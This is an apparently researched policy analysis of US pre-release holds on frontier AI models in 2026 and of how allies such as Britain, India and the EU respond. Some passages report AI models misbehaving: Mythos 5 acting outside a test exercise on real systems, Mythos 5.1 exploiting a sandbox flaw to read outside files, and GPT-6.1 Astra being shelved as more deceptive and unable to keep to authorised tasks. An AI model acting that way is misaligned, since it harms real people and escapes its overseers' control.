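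The aftermath of the Snowden leaks suggests that a unilateral American promise has limits. In 2014 the White House issued a presidential directive that gave foreigners additional safeguards against surveillance. It was public, in writing and from the president, so it was stronger than any assurance India reported. Kerry notes that distrust persisted, and that the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. In the second ruling, in 2020, the judges objected that the directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce against the American authorities in court.

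By September, Krishnan was recommending protection that did not depend on American promises. He called it "Mutually Assured Disruption", according to IANS's *India needs ‘mutually assured disruption’ strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). He argued that India should be able to keep operating if others deny it technology, and should become indispensable in enough parts of the global supply chain that they would hesitate to do so. He thought making everything at home was unrealistic and wanted India to stay open to foreign technology. His proposal addresses the one-sided dependence that had made a promise necessary, but India had only begun to build the chip and electronics industries he described.

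## From withdrawal to pre-release holds, late June to September 2026

The promise that Krishnan reported on 25 June protected access India already had. The next day, while the Pax Silica summit was still in session in Washington, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its most capable model, to only about 20 customers at the US government's request.

This was a pre-release hold, and over the summer the administration made such holds a standing system. Nobody abroad lost a tool already on general sale, and the government issued no order that a court or foreign ministry could read. Allies had asked in June whether Washington would cut them off again, and now they also needed to know when they would get each new model and whether American companies would get it first.

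### The request to OpenAI

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology office made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. In April the White House had objected to expanding access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had already decided on its own not to sell that model to the public. On Wednesday 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. According to The Information, Altman told staff in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

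OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected the government to approve customers one by one or to allow so few, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). One way to access the model was through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, according to Quartz.

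A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support the comparison. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, along with some building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete attack by itself. Anthropic had thought a model of this class too dangerous for general sale in April, so officials had some reason to examine GPT-5.6 before its public release.

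OpenAI considered its safeguards strong enough for a broad release within weeks. It accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to reach that release, but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from several groups, including cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". OpenAI sells to those partners, so it had a commercial reason to object. It accused the government of making everyone outside the preview wait, but not of favouring Americans.

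CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced the public launch and said it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman credits a "collaborative back and forth" with officials for "many changes" and calls the government's technical abilities "impressive". Neither side published a list of the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the extra testing made the model.

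### How a request differs from an order

A software company sued over Lutnick's letter of 12 June, and members of Congress questioned its legal basis. The request to OpenAI, by contrast, cited no export rule and threatened no penalty. Cybersecurity Dive found it notable that OpenAI was complying with a request rather than a binding order and asked the company why, but OpenAI did not reply.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models", so a company that refused a request would risk an order. This fits what Kessler told Congress in July, that companies now knew BIS had tools to use against those that did not cooperate. Conner accepts,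 however, that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

The White House denied that it was licensing anything. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes an official who objected to the words "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the 2 June order, but the disclaimer about licensing covers only one section of that order. The denial was probably legally correct, since nobody had invoked a statute against OpenAI, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with what Axios' source said about Lutnick wanting the government's approval. In its blog post, OpenAI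 took a middle position, saying it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government.

The wording matters to a foreign customer who wants to complain, because OpenAI can do little to help if the decision is Washington's, and the customer's government has nothing to raise with Washington if the decision is OpenAI's. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England had already faced this problem in May, when he believed that Anthropic was willing to share Mythos but could not explain what was holding it up.

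The new method also avoided the difficulty of sorting users by nationality. That difficulty had turned the June order into a worldwide shutdown, which gave American customers a reason to oppose it. Officials can leave foreign companies off a list of 20 named customers without inconveniencing the American companies on it, and the excluded companies have few allies in Washington.

Some of the opposition, however, was domestic. David Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic earlier in June, but after the request to OpenAI he warned against abandoning the president's pro-innovation strategy, citing the race with China. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

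### Whether any foreigners were on the lists

OpenAI did not name its first 20 or so customers or say what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On launch day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described them as apparently "a small set of US companies". The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI executives, who said at a briefing that they planned to add customers the following week, including some international partners, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. This suggests that the first list included few or no foreign partners.

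No foreign organisation is publicly known to have joined between then and 7 July, when OpenAI widened the preview worldwide. Approved American companies therefore probably had GPT-5.6 up to eleven days before any foreign competitor, though a foreign firm may have joined earlier without anyone reporting it.

The evidence on Anthropic's Mythos 5 is firmer. Lutnick's list of 26 June contained only American institutions. His letter of 30 June lifted the export controls but, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, still confined Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. If so, the foreign Glasswing partners were waiting because of the terms of the settlement, and not just because Anthropic was being careful.

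Some foreign public bodies got the models after the first American users did. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 by September. So the government did not bar foreigners altogether, but both known cases involved official security bodies, and a private bank or power company abroad could infer little from them about its own chances.

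A hospital group in Madrid could not have applied for access itself. It would have had to persuade OpenAI to propose it, and would then have depended on officials it might never speak to. OpenAI's executives said that the company simply sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, and that they could not share how officials decided. Critics in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) point out that the system had no published criteria and no appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and thought this was true even of the administration.

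An informal system can suit an ally with good connections. Japan got Mythos Preview in the spring because its finance minister could ask Bessent directly. Published criteria might have ruled out some of the Japanese banks or made them wait for an assessment. Countries whose ministers cannot get such a meeting have the most to gain from written rules.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

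On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (relayed in Constantin, 2026). Both companies had been running their own programmes for selected users, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Under a new government programme called Gold Eagle, they would need Washington's approval before including partners in a launch. According to Quartz (2026), Gold Eagle would create a central body to decide on access, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

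The White House replied that participation was voluntary. CNBC's anonymous sources are weak evidence by themselves, but their account matches what the companies had already disclosed. Altman had told his staff that officials were approving customers one at a time, and Anthropic had written on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government on access for its remaining partners. CNBC's account added that one body would do this permanently. A single office might have given allied governments somewhere to send requests, but nobody published an address or a procedure for doing so.

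The administration says that on 1 August it finished the review framework required by the June order. Three days later, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies taking part in the process would see the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

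People who had attended or heard about the meetings described some of the contents to the author of Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly.
- During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access to it.
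- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review.
- Open models are excluded, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts them once they have been released.

The phrase "national security risks" could be broader than the test in the June order, which was based only on a model's cyber abilities. A model that helped with biological weapons but was poor at hacking might now fall under review. Allied customers therefore had less idea than before which models officials would hold.

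The exemption for open models is better news for allies, because an open-weight model is the obvious fallback for a country that fears losing hosted access. But the exemption may not last, as The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. That could delay new American open models but would not affect existing copies.

Defenders of the officials told The Daily Signal that the secrecy protected national security and that the document was still changing. The security argument is reasonable for the benchmark, because a developer who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, but it is weak for the rules on who may become a partner. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, drew this distinction and said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

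Most American companies knew as little about the rules as foreign ones did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. In June she had complained that appointees were deciding on access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight" (quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*, Broadband Breakfast). These critics were concerned with American companies and American law, but if they forced the government to publish its rules, allies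 could read them too.

In August, the American non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments to enforce the request, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

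Demand for places grew anyway. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme in September as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no established criteria, and concluded that nobody could properly assess whether an organisation qualified. The paper, by Mingyan Liu, proposed that the federal standards agency NIST publish criteria based on an organisation's function. The proposal does not address foreign applicants, but a foreign electricity company could at least have argued that it met such a test, because it does the same job as an American one.

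Conner returned to the subject in the legal journal Lawfare on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it precludes sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be more serious for allies than not being mentioned in the framework. Without a ban, a developer can still give a foreign government a model on its own initiative, but under one, a developer that has joined the voluntary process would break its terms by doing so. The question was by then a practical one for Britain, which had tested American models before their release for years.

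### Which holds put allies behind

A foreign customer may be waiting for a model for several reasons, which affect its position against American competitors differently.

| Case in 2026 | Who decided | Who waited | Did any Americans have the model meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | All customers | No customers did |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | Everyone except approved American institutions | Yes |
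| Preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Everyone except about 20 approved customers | Almost certainly |
| Review under the August framework | The developer, by volunteering | All customers | US government agencies |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | All customers | No customers did |

The last case involved no reported government hold. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision affected allied and American companies equally, and kept both from building on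 a model that might have misled them. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Companies also give some customers early access without government prompting. When GPT-5.6 went on sale, Pietro Schirano, head of the software company MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it "for months". Developers choose such testers for their own reasons. A foreign firm can compete for a place by being a useful customer, but it has no similar way to compete for a government's trust.

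These cases are difficult to tell apart from outside because a customer sees only that a model has not arrived. The White House's position that release decisions belong to the companies makes this harder, since it means every pre-release hold is officially a company's own delay. OpenAI was open about the request in June, and Jain was open about the tests in September. If they had said nothing, an allied government would have struggled to find out which delay to protest.

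### What waiting costs

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay matters. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, that this horizon was doubling about every 110 days and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

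If the horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over a wait of *d* days. For a 30-day wait, that factor is 2^(30/110), or about 1.21, which is growth of 21 per cent. The last column below shows the same calculation for a user who is always *d* days behind a frontier of 27 hours.

| Wait | Where the figure comes from | Growth during the wait | Horizon of a user this far behind |
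|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | GPT-5.6, from first customers to public release | 9% | 25 hours |
| 30 days | Longest government review under the June order | 21% | 22 hours |
| 90 days | Longest review in the abandoned May draft | 76% | 15 hours |

The horizon lengthens by 21 per cent in 30 days and by 76 per cent in 90, which is more than three times as much because the growth compounds. A bank that got every model 90 days late would be using one that could handle tasks of about 15 hours when its competitors' model could handle 27-hour tasks.

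These figures describe a steady pattern of delays better than any single hold. Models improve in jumps, so a customer without access to GPT-5.6 missed its whole improvement over GPT-5.5 for 13 days, which the 9 per cent figure does not capture. The customer might also have had a substitute, because Anthropic's Fable 5 returned on 1 July and some people who tried both models preferred it to GPT-5.6. A company in an allied country therefore lacked both models only from 26 to 30 June, and could buy one about as good from Anthropic for the rest of the OpenAI hold. Competition between American developers gives allies some protection against a hold on one developer, but none against a framework that applies to them all.

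A time horizon also does not measure economic or security effects. A model that can handle tasks 21 per cent longer does not make a firm 21 per cent more productive, and the older model is good enough for much office work. But in cybersecurity, a short wait can do far more harm than these percentages suggest. If an attacker gets a new model first and uses it to find a flaw in a bank's systems, the bank gains little from receiving the same model a week later.

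How much a delay harms an ally also depends on who else is waiting. If a new model is ready on 1 September and the government reviews it for 30 days, a bank in Toronto and one in New York might both get it on 1 October, and neither gains on the other. But if the New York bank gets it on 1 September as a trusted partner, it has a month's lead. If that happens with every release, the horizon of the New York bank's model stays about 21 per cent longer, and the gap in hours grows as horizons lengthen.

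The longest gap of 2026 between American and allied access came before the government had a formal process. Glasswing's American launch partners had Mythos Preview in early April, and Japanese institutions got it about eight weeks later, in early June. At METR's rate, eight weeks brings growth of about 42 per cent.

Delaying all customers equally still has drawbacks. During September, both banks' systems would keep flaws that the new model could have found, and Chinese developers outside the framework would have a month to catch up with the models on sale. The review also puts allied governments at a disadvantage, since American agencies can use the model during those 30 days and allied agencies cannot unless someone gives them access.

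How much a review delays a release depends on when the review starts. A developer that submits an unfinished model can keep testing it while officials do the same, and may lose no time. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the review more accurate but adds more of the 30 days to the wait. Because the June order sets no date for public release once trusted partners have a model, a foreign company that isn't a trusted partner cannot know when its wait will end.

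## Britain's early testing of American models, stopped and restored, September and October 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, one allied agency with early access to American models, tested several in 2026 before their public release. But on 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position.

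Britain was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and a member of the Five Eyes. In the spring, its government had been the only foreign one with early access to Mythos Preview. Allies with weaker ties to Washington had little reason to expect more reliable access than Britain got.

### What the institute does and who benefits

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in November 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. Now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it studies what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes its aim of giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute has no power to demand a model or stop a release. Developers have shared models with it voluntarily. Dacombe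 (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, calls this arrangement "a system of patronage".

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also works through agreements with developers. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and are based on memorandums that the parties have since updated. But CAISI belongs to the department that took Fable 5 offline in June, so developers have a strong reason to keep it satisfied and risk much less by turning away the British testers.

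Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off, and the institute had left internet access on, as it usually did then. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute published its findings on 4 August and has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

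Early testing lets the British government find out whether a new model can break into systems that older ones could not, and start preparing before hackers get the model or one like it. Developers also benefit, because skilled outside testers may notice what their own staff have missed. After the Mythos 5 test, Anthropic acknowledged failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some outside cyber evaluations, and tightened its containment and monitoring.

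Anthropic later ran simulations in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. It cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. The institute had seen the older model misbehave and was well placed to check whether the newer one was better, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's testing.

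### Access for testing and access for use

The institute needs early access to a model for a few specialists, often with the safeguards off so that they can see what it could do if those safeguards failed. Customers such as banks need the finished product and a service they can depend on for years. If the institute loses access, the government has less time to prepare and must rely on the developer and American agencies to tell it what is coming, but British companies' software keeps working.

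In 2026 Britain often had one kind of access without the other.

| Model and launch | Testing by the institute | Use in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Before the rollout | Banks still had no access on 29 May |
| Mythos 5, June | Under way in July | At first only approved American institutions regained access after the June shutdown |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | None before release | Not available at launch, but Fable 5.1 was on general sale |
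| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Around the time of release | Available from launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Reportedly on hold until US agencies had tested them | Available from launch |

In the spring, British officials could study Mythos Preview, but British banks could not use it to find flaws in their own systems. In September, by contrast, a London software company could buy Fable 5.1 while the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. The institute could have opened an ordinary Fable account, but the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the hacking it wanted to observe, and testing after the release would have been too late to influence it.

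The promise that India reported in June would therefore protect the London company, which already has its model, but not the institute, which always needs a model it has not yet received.

### What happened in September

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not get to test before release. Anthropic had given similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. eWeek points out that the institute had tested Mythos 5 when that model was also restricted to selected US organisations, so the restriction does not fully explain why the institute was left out.

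The pause in outside cyber evaluations is another possible reason. The pause was only partial, since Anthropic reports that an outside partner tested Mythos 5.1 and saw it use a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic may still have been wary of repeating the kind of test that had gone wrong in Britain. But its announcement mentioned talks with the US government, and more direct evidence of Washington's involvement soon emerged.

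On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The office was one of the two White House offices behind the June request over GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters summarised the aim as making sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

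It is unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to the three that the companies had launched on 22 September, while other reports mention only new models. If Kelly is right, customers could already use those models when Politico published its story, and keeping them from the institute at that point would have done little for American security.

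The date of the request is also unclear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the request prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which would mean the White House made it before 1 September. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates it to late September, too late to explain Anthropic's decision. The official's claim about a long-standing policy favours the earlier date. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September, although OpenAI classed that model's cyber abilities as "critical". Either US agencies had already finished with Astra, or officials applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

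Neither company is known to have resisted. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Both companies declined to comment. As with GPT-5.6, the government made a request and is not reported to have cited any legal power.

The British government said little in public, although politicians had spoken freely about the June shutdown. Before news of the request broke, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1. Others in Britain were more worried. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI, and Dacombe wrote that officials suspected the institute's access now depended on staying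 in favour with the US government as well as the companies.

### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Butcher, the decision followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, so if the restriction covered it too, the US government had limited a British government body's access to models from a company based in the same city.

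The White House is not known to have published a statement or given a reason. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions. Reuters saw the change as a sign that the US was softening its attitude to international work on AI safety, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents.

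Narayan's lobbying is the most likely explanation, though the only evidence for it is one newspaper's account. Another possible explanation is that US agencies had finished testing the models they were worried about, but the restriction on those models would then have ended without the White House needing to change its policy.

The restored access covered unreleased models, but it came almost six weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released, too late for the institute to test that model beforehand.

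### A dispute about order, or access at Washington's discretion

The American official presented the matter as a question of who tests first, and some evidence supports this. The White House asked the companies to wait for American tests, a much smaller demand than a permanent ban, and relented 17 days after the request became public. An official had given a similar reason for keeping Fable 5 offline in June.

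The timing of the reversal also makes it seem less likely that the White House was trying to punish Britain. If it had wanted to use access as leverage over British policy, it would have had good reason to hold out longer. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, had recently told the United Nations that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves and had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in their work. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to give a speech arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

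The official did not explain why British testers had to wait for American ones to finish. The two countries can test at the same time. In late 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. British testers are also unlikely to attack American systems, and flaws they find can be fixed for everyone.

The strongest argument for caution was the Mythos 5 incident, in which a British test affected real people and organisations, but no American official is reported to have cited it. Giving more testers access also increases the risk of a leak. But Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Excluding a small team in London would remove only a small part of that risk.

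There is a case that Britain's access is at Washington's discretion, whatever officials intended. A White House office made a request without legal force, and at least one company apparently complied. Britain regained access when the White House changed its mind, and neither government published terms that would prevent a repeat. Before September, if one developer had turned the institute away, it could still have tested the others' models, but a White House request to several developers at once removes that option.

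Both readings are probably right. American officials seem to have wanted to see new models first, and Britain could do little about the delay except lobby them. Lobbying worked for Britain, whose institute the companies value and whose ministers can get a hearing in Washington, but most allies have neither advantage.

On 23 October Anthropic and the institute published separate reports on the Mythos 5 incident, so the two were still cooperating. But both reports concern a test from before the dispute, so they are not evidence that the institute had received newer models.

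The reversal also left it unclear whether US agencies would still test models first. If they take most of the time before a release, British testers may have too little left to do their work well. Two days after the Telegraph's story, Conner asked whether the unpublished American framework lets developers share models with foreign governments, which the story had not made clear.

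## What partner countries did to reduce the risk, June to December 2026

Britain recovered its early access to American models by lobbying the White House. Governments and companies that could not count on being heard there looked for ways to depend less on that access. Some put money into their own models and computers, and others kept an open-weight model or a second supplier in reserve. Several analysts wanted allies to bargain with what Washington needs from them. These measures protect against different events, since a company that can cope with suddenly losing a model may still get the next one months late.

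| Response | If Washington withdraws a model in use | If a new model reaches allies late | What the user still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a frontier model | Users keep working | Matters little if the home model is as good | American chips, and probably American coding tools |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Users keep working with a weaker model | Little help | Chips, and a developer willing to publish the next version |
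| Paying a second hosted supplier | Users switch, unless the order covers that supplier too | Helps only if the second supplier's new model is on sale | The second supplier and its government |
| Bargaining for access | May deter or shorten the withdrawal | May secure equal treatment | Washington's willingness to keep the bargain |

### National and European models

The European Commission published the largest programme, its technology sovereignty package, on 3 June 2026, nine days before Fable 5 went offline. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said when she presented it, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch" (quoted in Lascano Tribin, 2026, *Europe wants more than promises from American tech*).

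The €422 billion often cited for the package is the sum of four estimates of need in the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026).

| Purpose | Estimated need | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | €120 billion | Public and private investors |
| Data centres, by 2036 | €200 billion | Mostly private investors |
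| Cloud and AI initiatives, including AI Factories and Gigafactories | €100 billion | No breakdown |
| Open-source software, over seven years | €2 billion | Public and private investors |

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) calls these figures mostly "mobilisation targets", with public funds meant to draw in private capital, and none of them is a budget. The main public source would be a new European Competitiveness Fund in the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, which was still a proposal. Part of the €100 billion continues older programmes, since the AI Factories, which are publicly supported computing centres, were already starting to operate. The Commission also suggested a sovereign fund for technology but did not give its size, according to Start Magazine's *Microchips, data centers and a sovereign fund*. The amount of new public money is therefore unknown, but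 certainly far below €422 billion. The French consultancy Asteres estimates that the EU pays €264 billion a year for American cloud software, according to Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity*. Even the full €422 billion, spread over about ten years, equals only about nineteen months of that spending.

Little of the package would arrive soon. It includes a European factory for the most advanced chips, costing about €30 billion, but Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU’s autonomy* reports that under the draft, pilot production would come only between 2030 and 2033.

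The package would also change what public bodies can buy. It would set four levels of assurance for cloud providers that hold public data, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft would already qualify for the lowest level, and could qualify for the second through ventures majority-owned by a European partner. They would need a special exception for the third. The fourth would require full European control but apply to only about 1 per cent of public-sector data. The Commission left out a "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation. France wanted such a preference, while Germany preferred a more inclusive approach. Parliament and the member states could still amend the text. In November, members of the European Parliament were still calling for public bodies to buy more European cloud services, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech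 firms replace the US giants?* (2026).

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, responded directly to the shutdown in a short note published on 15 June, *Dependence Day?* (2026). The council welcomed the Commission's work on supply but thought Europe was doing too little to create demand, and called for a European preference in public purchasing and for tax or regulatory incentives. It wanted governments to reserve part of their public supercomputers, such as Jupiter in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, for frontier research. It also saw a chance to recruit foreign staff from American laboratories, though it admitted that France offered very few frontier jobs outside Mistral and AMI Labs.

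The Council's most useful warning was that hosting American models in French data centres would not prevent a cut-off, although it might give France some leverage in negotiations. France was attracting large investments in data centres, which politicians often present as a gain in sovereignty.

Programmes elsewhere were smaller, and most predated the shutdown. Sacra's investor research, *$100B sovereign AI boom*, puts India's national AI mission at $1.1 billion. The mission supports Sarvam AI, whose Indian-language model has 105 billion parameters, while government platforms stay on Amazon's cloud. South Korea and Japan have budgets of several billion dollars for chips and models. Sacra also counts a $41 billion investment in OpenAI as Japanese policy, but the investor was SoftBank, a private company, and a minority stake gives Tokyo no say over an American export order. Canada had set aside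 2 billion Canadian dollars for computing in 2024. According to *Sovereign Compute*, Britain set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April and built the Isambard-AI supercomputer from American chips, without trying to create a national model laboratory.

These sums could pay for good regional models, which matter for languages that American developers neglect, but not for a replacement for Fable 5. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes on how medium-sized powers should handle AI, discussed the cost of a replacement in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded while Fable 5 was offline. He estimated that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. The Commission expects each of its planned gigafactories to have the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, so Leicht's project would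 need about forty gigafactories.

He also saw obstacles that money would not remove. Washington could refuse to export the chips, or cut the project's engineers off from American coding agents, which now do much of the work inside frontier laboratories. It could also retaliate in an unrelated area, such as tariffs or intelligence for Ukraine. Delay makes all these problems worse, and he guessed that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost. He thought the project would probably never happen.

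Leicht nevertheless took the idea more seriously than he had before. In February, in *Import Imperatives*, he had warned middle powers against concluding they should build their own frontier systems. After the shutdown he wrote, in *The Moonshot*, that sceptics like himself had dismissed sovereign frontier development "too readily". He argues that every cheaper strategy is a bet either that Washington will behave or that being a few months behind won't matter much, and that if both bets fail, a country will need a model equal to the American ones.

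European researchers disagreed about whether anything less than an equal model is worth having. In expert statements collected by the Science Media Center and reported by The Decoder, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" in two years, and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity a new competitor would need. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy set a lower standard, defining digital sovereignty as the ability to keep using critical technology during a conflict. A weaker European model can meet Holz's standard for a tax office or a hospital's paperwork, but not for a bank that needs to find the flaws an attacker with a frontier model would find.

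### Open-weight models

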